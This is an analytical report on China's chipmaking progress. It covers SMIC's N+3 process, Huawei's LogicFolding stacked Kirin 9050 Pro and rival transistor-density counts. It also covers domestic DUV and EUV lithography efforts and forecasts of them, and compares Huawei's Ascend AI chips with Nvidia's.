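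In late 2025, observers again speculated about SMIC's manufacturing process, this time for the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. They guessed that it was a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. TechInsights' measurements showed a third 7 nm generation, N+3. It was denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to the firm's *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). At the end of 2025, Huawei's flagship phone still did not use the 5 nm process expected for 2024.

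N+3 is still an advance. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. By their measurements, SMIC reduced both the spacing between transistor gates and the height of the rows that hold them by about 9.5% from N+2, enough to fit about 22% more transistors into the same area. SMIC also saved space through layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly on top of the gates instead of beside them.

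The 32.5-nanometre pitch they measured for N+3's finest wires attracted more attention than it deserved. It is tighter than the 36 nanometres in processors that Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process, but N+3's finest wires only make connections inside small groups of transistors. Intel has also moved its power wiring to the back of the wafer, so it doesn't need to pack the signal wires on the front as tightly. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocked the idea that N+3 was a shock to the industry. It put SMIC six years behind, up from four in 2023.

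In performance tests, Apple's low-power processor core is 20% faster at integer arithmetic than the main core of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core design and partly to SMIC's manufacturing process.

TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's newest chips, is about twice as dense as N+3, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that advantage through 2030. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about as dense as the process TSMC used to make Huawei's phone chips in 2020. SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer to get there. They think a later N+5 could reach about 164 million by moving some wiring to the back of the wafer, at a much higher cost than with EUV.

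SMIC may not remain the only Chinese foundry with the N+2 and N+3 processes. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it is licensing both, at the government's direction, to Hua Hong, the company behind Project 909.

### Folding a phone chip

Huawei's way around SMIC's density limit is a method it calls LogicFolding. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's chip business, described it in May 2026 in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*.

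A processor can run only as fast as its slowest signal path, and long wires slow signals down. LogicFolding spreads a circuit over two dies that face each other, so short vertical connections can replace long horizontal wires. Hybrid bonding joins the dies by fusing tiny copper pads on their surfaces. Huawei spaces the pads 1.5 micrometres apart, allowing about 440,000 connections per square millimetre. On one processor core, He reports, folding shortened the wiring by about 30% and removed more than half of the amplifiers that carry the timing signal.

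Huawei launched its first product with a folded chip on 1 October 2026. The Mate 90 Pro Max uses the folded Kirin 9050 Pro, while cheaper Mate 90 models use the Kirin 9030 and 9035 (Chu 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Huawei claims the folded chip has 55% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous chip. It also claims power savings of 66% in the AI processor, 58% in graphics and 41% in the main processor core, according to a report from before the launch (Li 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

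Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the 41% power saving and a claimed 13% increase in top clock speed at different settings. In the power test, the folded chip ran at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the older chip at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage, so these settings alone would cut power by about 39%. Huawei says the two chips performed equally in the test. If so, the benefit of folding is that the chip can do the same work at a lower voltage, but a user can't get the full power saving and the top speed at the same time.

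An independent teardown by Kurnal Insights showed that Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro has two dies of 120.65 square millimetres each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Together they contain about 70% more silicon than the Kirin 9030 Pro's single die of roughly 140 square millimetres, so Huawei needs more of SMIC's wafer capacity for each phone.

The reviewer Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi reports that the upper die appears to use N+3 and the lower one N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. Major blocks such as the main processor core span both dies. Most of that core's calculating circuits are on the upper die, and its cache (fast working memory) is on the lower one. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*,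 Downing (2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits.

This design counts as LogicFolding because He's definition includes memory, but it is closer to existing products than the name suggests. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die, although with far fewer connections between the layers. An AI chip would gain the most computing power from having calculating circuits on both layers, and this phone chip has done little to test that arrangement.

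The investment research firm Bernstein called the chip an underrated breakthrough and estimated that it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, according to 凤凰网. TechInsights' figure of six years is compatible with this estimate because it refers to SMIC's manufacturing process rather than the finished chip.

### Two ways of counting transistors

Huawei says the density of its phone chips rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than the 224 million for TSMC's N3P, but Huawei calculates density differently.

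Ahmad and Wagner use a standard industry measure, a weighted average of two common building blocks: a simple logic gate (60%) and a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit (40%). Huawei uses a simpler formula:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × row height)

Each position along a row holds two transistors that share a gate. With the teardown's measurements for N+3, the formula gives 2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm), or 154 million transistors per square millimetre, almost exactly Huawei's figure for 2025. The formula counts every position as full, but real circuits need gaps between neighbouring blocks. The simple logic gate in the industry measure, for example, has four transistors but takes up three positions, which works out at about 103 million per square millimetre. The figures of 113 and 155 describe the same process and differ because they come from different formulas.

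For the 2026 chip, Huawei also adds up the transistors on both layers and divides by the area of one. The 238 million transistors are an average of 119 million on each layer. Counting both layers is a reasonable way to describe how much fits into a phone, but it doesn't mean that SMIC can print smaller transistors.

The table gives both counts in millions of transistors per square millimetre of chip footprint. Ahmad and Wagner converted Huawei's planned figures for 2030 and 2031 to the industry measure, and the Kirin 9050 Pro figure uses the same ratio.

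| Product or plan | Layers | Huawei's count | Industry measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) | 1 | 155 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) | 2 | 238 | about 175 |
| Huawei's plan for 2030 | not stated | 292 | 215 |
| Huawei's plan for 2031 | not stated | 400 | 295 |
| TSMC N3P | 1 | – | 224 |
| AMD MI450X, an AI chip (2026) | 2 | – | 460 |

By the industry measure, Huawei's two layers combined are less dense than one layer of N3P. The AMD figure, a theoretical one for two stacked TSMC processes, is already well above what Huawei plans for 2031. A forecasting question about Chinese transistor density could resolve either way depending on which count it uses.

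Under Huawei's plan, density rises by only about 5% a year from 2026 to 2030, then jumps by 37% in 2031. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend the first period folding more of each chip, since two full layers would hold at most about 310 million by Huawei's count. The jump could come from a third layer or from several smaller improvements. Ahmad and Wagner suggest limited use of EUV as another possibility.

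### What stacking does to yield

The yield formula shows why Huawei started with phones. In Epoch AI's example, the same defect density (about 0.0026 per square millimetre) gave yields of 70% for phone-sized dies and 12% for 800-square-millimetre dies. If Huawei stacks two dies without testing them first, the chance that both work is 49% for the small dies (0.70 × 0.70) and about 1.5% for the large ones (0.12 × 0.12).

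Testing the dies before bonding would help a great deal, because the manufacturer could then pair only good ones. The table assumes that every bond succeeds.

| Starting with 200 dies | 137 mm² dies | 800 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Working stacks if bonded untested | 49 | 1 or 2 |
| Working stacks if tested first | 70 | 12 |

Huawei bonds whole wafers together before cutting them into dies, so it can't choose which dies to pair. An engineering professor quoted in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* says Huawei chose this method because export controls make the tools for bonding individual dies harder to buy, but Epoch AI lists both kinds of bonding tool as not under export controls. Whole-wafer bonding also makes very fine alignment easier, which may have been an equally important reason for the choice.

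These percentages are too pessimistic for a real AI chip, because designers can switch off faulty circuits and Huawei doesn't have to use the largest possible die. Its 2026 AI chips use logic dies of about 400 square millimetres. Stacking two of them saves space, but the stack would have the same 12% chance of being free of defects as a single flat die of 800 square millimetres, because the total area of silicon is the same.

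The paper by He gives a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy". The figure appears to describe not finished chips but the vertical connections, where spares can replace failures. 凤凰网 notes that Huawei has limited the folded chip to its most expensive phones, and suggests that the yield of the complete package may still be low. High prices or limited wafer supply could also explain that choice.

### From phones to AI chips

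Huawei plans to use LogicFolding only in phone chips for several more years, then bring it to AI chips with the Ascend 990 around 2030. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the July version of He's paper kept that date. The delay gives Huawei time to improve its bonding on phone chips, which are small, run fairly cool and sell in large numbers.

Heat is the most obvious obstacle, because in a stack the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip uses about 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (September 2026), He responds that moving data uses most of a chip's energy, so shorter wires mean less heat. Huawei's phone measurements support this argument at equal performance, but they don't settle it for data centres, where operators want to run large chips at full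 speed for long periods.

Power also has to pass through the stack. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die of the Kirin 9050 Pro, and the space around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area. An Ascend chip needs much more current, so it will probably have to give up more area or use a different arrangement.

He's paper describes two further problems. The wafers in a stack can come from different batches or even different processes, and small differences between their transistors can disrupt the timing of signals that cross between them. Design software is also built for flat chips. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, but Huawei needs software that can arrange an entire AI chip across several layers.

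China has some advantages here. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in flash memory, although memory runs cooler and tolerates defects better than logic. Chinese companies can still import most of the equipment for a two-layer stack. Stacks of three or more layers rely more on vertical connections, and export controls cover more of the tools for etching and filling those.

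If Huawei solves these problems, stacking could help with memory as well as arithmetic. In today's AI chips, data enters the logic die through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for connections. Memory bonded directly above or below the logic could connect across the die's whole surface.

Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's A16, a 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates their combined density at more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre if both layers use A16. Huawei's Ascend chip due that year would have a single layer at about 137 million, roughly a quarter of that. Even Huawei's 2031 target, converted to the industry measure, is only about 60% of the Feynman estimate.

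## Chinese-built lithography machines and the forecasts about them

SMIC prints its densest chips on imported immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine, so foreign governments can limit how many more it buys. Chinese-built immersion machines would let foundries make more of the chips they make now, while EUV machines would let them make denser ones. In 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began producing immersion machines, and a government project already had an EUV prototype. Forecasts of when these machines will matter differ by more than ten years, partly because the forecasters answered different questions.

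### What a scanner has to do

Engineers call a modern lithography machine a scanner. It lights up a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and sweeps a shrunken image of that pattern across a small area of the wafer. Covering a whole wafer takes close to 100 of these exposures. A scanner that handles 140 wafers an hour, about half as many as a recent ASML immersion model, therefore has about a quarter of a second per exposure.

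In an immersion scanner, light from an argon fluoride laser passes through a column of lenses. A film of water between the last lens and the wafer lets the optics use a wider cone of light, which shrinks the finest detail the scanner can print from about 62 nanometres to 43. But a bubble in the water or a stray droplet can spoil the pattern.

The wafer rides on a moving platform, the stage, which has to stay in step with the mask to within a few nanometres. The stage also has to place each layer accurately on top of the earlier ones. This accuracy, called overlay, has to be especially good at a foundry that relies on multipatterning.

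EUV is harder in almost every respect. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), powerful lasers hit tin droplets 25 micrometres wide and turn them into plasma, which gives off the EUV light. Most materials, including air, absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. After ten reflections about 3% is left (0.7¹⁰), so a weak light source makes the machine very slow.

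Electron-beam machines can write tiny patterns without a mask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* likens the process to drawing with a very fine pen, because the beam covers the wafer point by point. This suits research and mask-making but is far too slow for volume production.

A prototype scanner can print the right pattern and still be of little use to a factory. The table compares two hypothetical machines making a chip that must pass through the scanner 30 times.

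| | Production machine | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 140 | 40 |
| Share of the day it runs | 90% | 30% |
| Wafer passes per day | 3,024 | 288 |
| Dies spoiled in each pass | 0.1% | 3% |
| Dies that survive 30 passes | 97% | 40% |
| **Good output per day, in full wafers** | **98** | **4** |

The production machine makes about 25 times as many good chips, though a photograph of one successful die from each would look the same.

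### ASML's path to volume production

ASML is the only company that has taken EUV from prototype to factory use. The dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | An industry consortium begins commercial EUV development; ASML joins in 1999 |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships its first demonstration machines |
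| 2010 | ASML ships the NXE:3100, its first full prototype |
| 2017 | ASML ships the NXE:3400B, its first model for volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially, for 7 nm chips |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV for 5 nm chips |

ASML needed 13 years to get from a demonstration machine to commercial chips, including seven between the full prototype and the volume-production model. It spent more than €6 billion on the work. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the effort going, and their engineers tested the machines on real wafers. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* likewise stresses long-term private investment, along with government support at several points.

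Immersion machines extended older DUV technology, but they also took years to develop. ASML shipped its first in 2004. It followed with the NXT:1950i, the first model in its main product line, in 2009 and the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, in 2015. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018.

### Official targets and SMEE

China's government has wanted its own scanners for more than 20 years. In 2002 a state research programme hired the newly founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) to build a dry 193-nanometre machine, the generation before immersion. The effort fell well short, and the government renewed it in 2008.

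The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 then set deadlines. According to CSIS, Chinese companies were to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and China was to produce immersion machines before 2025. The roadmap also called for domestic EUV machines.

China missed the first target by a wide margin. SMEE built a prototype of its 90 nm scanner, the SSA600, in 2011 but has sold almost no units. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE did better with machines for chip packaging, where the patterns are much coarser, and spun that business off in 2025.

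SMEE's next scanner, the SSA800, is a 28 nm machine, meaning it should handle a 28 nm process without heavy multipatterning. The AI Futures Project found little evidence of it beyond statements and rumours. In December 2023, an SMEE shareholder announced online that SMEE had built a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. Two years later, a government contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number revived the rumours, but that machine was probably a less advanced type that uses 248 nm light.

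SMEE showed a new generation of scanners in November 2026. It claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking models were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The percentage is weak evidence of independence from foreign suppliers, because the rest could include the lens or the laser. It also doesn't measure the machines' speed or overlay.

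### The immersion machines of 2026

A different group of companies overtook SMEE. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the equipment maker SiCarrier, with volume production planned for 2027 at the earliest. SiCarrier has close ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Two days later, Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a report that The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna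 in 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan. It has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

Even if Aishengna started on time by its own schedule, it was at least a year and a half behind the roadmap. Five machines are also few to call "mass production", given that ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, estimates that China already has about 350 advanced ASML machines running, so the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would add about 7% to that fleet if they worked equally well.

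The Chinese immersion machines probably don't perform as well as ASML's. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that making "a handful" of immersion machines is different from making ones that maintain yield, overlay and speed over thousands of wafer runs. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) called the step a move towards "limited commercial deployment", which fits the evidence better than The Information's headline.

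Reports since then show progress in testing. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that chipmakers were checking them in their factories. A day earlier, Reuters had described the deliveries as still to come. According to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September that SMIC and Huawei were both testing the machine that Yuliangsheng had helped develop.

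According to the same report, the machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came out of older ASML machines, Aishengna can build only as many scanners as it can find lenses for, and finding enough for five machines would be much easier than for 20. A Chinese lens would remove that limit but might be worse.

Factories also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that scanners print on. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type used in immersion scanners, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A factory with a completely Chinese scanner would still depend on imports if it couldn't get Chinese photoresist.

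Export controls have given Chinese chipmakers more reason to put up with an inferior machine. A foundry that can buy from ASML gets higher yields and more wafers per hour, so for years SMEE had no customers willing to help it improve. Huawei now pays for work at lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, a role that a Bernstein analyst compared to project management. SMIC is among those testing the machines, which gives the Chinese programme the kind of customer help that ASML relied on and SMEE lacked.

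### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips. Its builders had help from former ASML employees and used parts from older ASML machines and from Canon and Nikon. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to the text of the report posted on SemiWiki, an industry forum.

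An earlier and much bolder claim has already failed. In March 2025, AleksandarK's *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* described an EUV system at a Huawei site in Dongguan that vaporised tin between two electrodes instead of hitting droplets with a laser. Trial production was to start in the third quarter of 2025 and mass manufacturing in 2026. The Reuters report came out after the first deadline and described a machine that had not produced a working chip. In August 2026, James still described China's EUV effort as a prototype that had produced no chips.

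There were three pieces of EUV news later in 2026, none of which changes the picture much:

- Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, report that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. A complete machine would help engineers see how the parts fit together. But an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and measuring a finished mirror doesn't teach anyone how to polish one.
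- In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).
- A Chinese start-up demonstrated an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported the same month. ASML designed its first volume-production model around a source of about 250 watts. With the same optics and photoresist, a 15-watt source would need about 17 times as long for each exposure.

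### What the crowds and experts predicted

The earliest of the main forecasts comes from a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, which asked seven industry experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. The AI Futures Project criticises this wording as vague, since "competitive" could refer to technology, price or market share. The experts' view of the obstacles may be more useful than their dates. They rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. The role of former ASML staff in the EUV prototype supports that judgement.

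The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collected forecasts from volunteers for the American think tank RAND, asked much more precise questions. The first, *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022), asked whether SMEE would add a new lithography machine to its website that year. Sixty people took part, and their final forecast was 3%. SMEE did not list one, so the forecast had a Brier score of 0.0009, close to perfect. But the outcome depended on what SMEE chose to list on its website as much as on its engineering.

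In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether one would produce argon fluoride immersion (ArFi) machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026. The initiative's question about EUV machines set a threshold of 90 wafers an hour, to be met before 1 January 2030. Both thresholds were about half the speed of an ASML machine of the time, and both questions excluded machines for research, prototyping or demonstration.

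In early November 2024, the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the probability at 25% for DUV and 32% for EUV. By the time the questions closed at the end of the month, the forecasts had risen to 37% and 45%.

The initiative never scored these questions, because it closed them long before their deadlines. The DUV question can be scored now, and the answer is almost certainly no. The machine SMIC was testing in 2025 was a prototype, which the rules excluded, and Aishengna's production did not begin until 2026.

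| Forecast that China would produce high-volume DUV machines before 2026 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, early November 2024 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Crowd, final | 37% | 0.14 |
| Always answering 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The crowd thought the correct outcome was more likely, but its forecast became less accurate over the month. The starting probability of 10 to 30% suggested earlier for promises with a target date would have scored between 0.01 and 0.09. But one event isn't enough to show which method is better, and a forecaster who always doubted Chinese progress would have scored better than all of them on this question.

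That problem also affects RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026), which compared the crowd's forecasts with those of an expert panel. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, discuss their reasons and revise. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the study, which has the same title. Only the 2026 deadline had passed when RAND published the study, so the experts' advantage can be based on only one outcome. The comparison will be more informative after 2030.

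Company leaders and analysts have made looser predictions:

- In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind.
- In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's own EUV machines could have been described as pre-commercial at any time from 2006 to 2019.
- In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected China to have its own advanced lithography machines by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*.
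- The same month an analyst judged China's EUV technology to be where ASML's was in 2004, Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reported. ASML's customers needed another 16 years to reach 5 nm production with EUV, so at ASML's pace China would get there in 2042.

None of these comes with a probability, and "advanced" in Huang's forecast could include a good immersion machine.

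### ASML's history as a base rate

The AI Futures Project makes the most detailed forecast. It estimates when Chinese immersion machines will reach large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips, and when Chinese EUV machines will do so for 5 nm chips. It estimates each date in two ways.

The first method adds the time the world's industry took to the year China started. For EUV, 23 years passed between the 1997 consortium and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, the year of the Made in China 2025 plan, gives 2038. Adding them to 2021, when Huawei and its partners began to work seriously on chipmaking equipment, gives 2044.

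The forecast's second method treats China's best machine, the 2025 EUV prototype, as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production. The same interval would put 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines in 2037 to 2039.

| Milestone | From the length of the industry's effort | From the best current machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
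| EUV for 5 nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rest on the history of one company. The results also depend on the choice of dates. For immersion machines, the first method adds 30 years (from the first DUV research machine to 7 nm production) to SMEE's founding in 2002, or 27 years (from ASML's first DUV product to 7 nm production) to SMEE's first similar product in 2011. These pairings make sense, but swapping the intervals would widen the range from 2032–2038 to 2029–2041.

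The July news could bring the second method's estimate forward by a year, to 2032 to 2035. The forecast treated Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equivalent to a 2007 ASML machine and expected a Chinese counterpart to the 2009 NXT:1950i in 2027, but Aishengna's 2026 machines may already be that good.

China could beat ASML's pace for several reasons. Its engineers know which approaches worked. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, for example, and they can skip that step. They can also hire ASML's former staff, study its machines and use stolen documents. The latest round of the Big Fund aims to invest $48 billion in chips and names lithography as a target, whereas ASML's suppliers did not know whether EUV would ever be profitable. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up software, simulation and experiments, but is unsure by how much.

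Other differences could slow China down. ASML worked with the best chipmakers and with Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, which already led the world in their fields, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. Export controls on other chipmaking equipment also make it harder to test a scanner on an advanced process, because engineers need a reliable production line to tell whether the scanner or some other step caused a defect.

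Most of China's advantages shorten the search for a design, but ASML spent much of its time making a known design reliable in customers' factories. Money and foreign experts also help with reliability, but every round of testing still takes machines, wafers and time. The base rates therefore seem a better starting point than 2030 for estimating when the machines will reach full commercial use, although China has a better chance of beating those rates than a company starting from scratch would.

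Leading Chinese academics and executives from companies including YMTC suggested that the plan for the years to 2030 should aim for a secure 28 nm production chain, stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment. A trial line in 2030 would fit fairly well with large-scale use a few years later.

### Why similar questions get different answers

Users of online forecasting sites predict much earlier dates than the AI Futures Project does. DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* They gave an 85% chance in September 2025, when the question had 37 forecasters, and 80% that November. The table compares this with other forecasts about Chinese EUV.

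| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| China manufactures a "fully functional" EUV machine | Median date June 2027 (Metaculus, November 2025) |
| The Shenzhen prototype makes working chips | 2028 (government goal) or 2030 (people close to the project) |
| A Chinese organisation produces machines that handle 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2024) |
| A Chinese firm markets an EUV machine | 80% before 2033 (Metaculus, November 2025) |
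| A Chinese factory uses EUV in volume production | 90% before 2033 (Metaculus, November 2025) |
| Chinese EUV machines are in large-scale commercial use for 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 (AI Futures Project, June 2026) |

ASML's history shows that these events can be years apart. ASML could be said to have "produced" an EUV machine in 2006 and perhaps to have "marketed" one in 2010, but "use in volume production" came in 2019. The AI Futures Project's second method, applied to those steps, implies that China would have a full prototype like the NXE:3100 between 2027 and 2029, a volume-production model between 2034 and 2036, and 5 nm production between 2037 and 2039.

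On that timetable, a Chinese firm could well market some kind of EUV machine before 2033, so the 80% forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with the later dates. The 45% forecast is harder to defend, because it requires a machine fit for volume production before 2030.

Metaculus users thought volume production with EUV (90%) more likely than a Chinese firm marketing a machine (80%). The wording of the questions allows this, because a Chinese factory could use imported machines if export controls ended, or Huawei could build machines for its own partners and never offer them for sale.

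Forecasts on the play-money prediction site Manifold show a similar spread. In January 2025 its users gave China a 56% chance of "inventing" its own version of ASML's EUV machine by 2030 and a 48% chance of having a domestic EUV maker by then, according to a copy of Manifold's *Will China have a commercial, domestically-built EUV machine*. They gave only a 10% chance of a "commercial" machine by the end of 2027. By April 2025 they had raised that to 26%, and they put the chance of a commercial machine by the end of 2026 at 10%. If none appears in the final weeks of December 2026, the forecast for that year will earn a good Brier score of 0.01.

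The next deadline for immersion machines is the end of 2027. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that someone would use a Chinese-made immersion machine in volume production by then. The forecast looks reasonable, because chipmakers were testing the first five machines by mid-2026, and a single machine making an undemanding layer of an older chip might be enough to count. Even if the forecast proves right, it will still be unclear when such machines could make 7 nm AI chips in quantity.

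## Huawei's Ascend chips and clusters compared with Nvidia's

Huawei once sold an AI chip that had better specifications than Nvidia's. In August 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei launched the Ascend 910 and called it the world's most powerful AI processor. The 910 reached 256 TFLOPS in FP16, about twice the 125 of Nvidia's V100. Huawei also said the chip trained a standard image-recognition model about twice as fast as other mainstream chips.

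Huawei's lead ended after nine months, in May 2020, when Nvidia announced the A100, which reached 312 TFLOPS. That same month, the US government issued the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two logic dies to reach about 800 TFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei had roughly tripled its best FP16 speed in six years, while Nvidia's had risen about 18-fold, to roughly 2,250 TFLOPS in the B200.

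### Specifications side by side

Huawei added FP8 and FP4 with the Ascend 950. It designed a PR version of that chip for prefill and recommendation systems and a DT version for decode and training, and it plans the same two versions of the 960. The 2025 roadmap comes from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's chairmen. The table's arithmetic speeds for the 960DT come from *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), and that chip's memory figures come from *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026). The 960PR and 980 figures come from *2027-re csúszik a Huawei Ascend 960 AI-chipje* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). Speeds are for dense computation, in PFLOPS.

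| Chip | Date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | – | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Shipped |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Shipped |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Due by 31 December |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Announced |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | ? | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | Announced |
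| Ascend 970 (2025 plan) | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | ? | 14.4 TB/s | Announced |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | ? | 28 | 384 GB | ? | Announced |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | – | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | Shipped |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 4.5 | 9 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | Shipped |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | Shipped |
| Nvidia Rubin | H2 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | In production |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (Epoch AI's estimates) | 2027–2028 | ? | 38 | 256 GB | 31 TB/s | Announced |
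| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | ? | ? | ? | ? | Announced |

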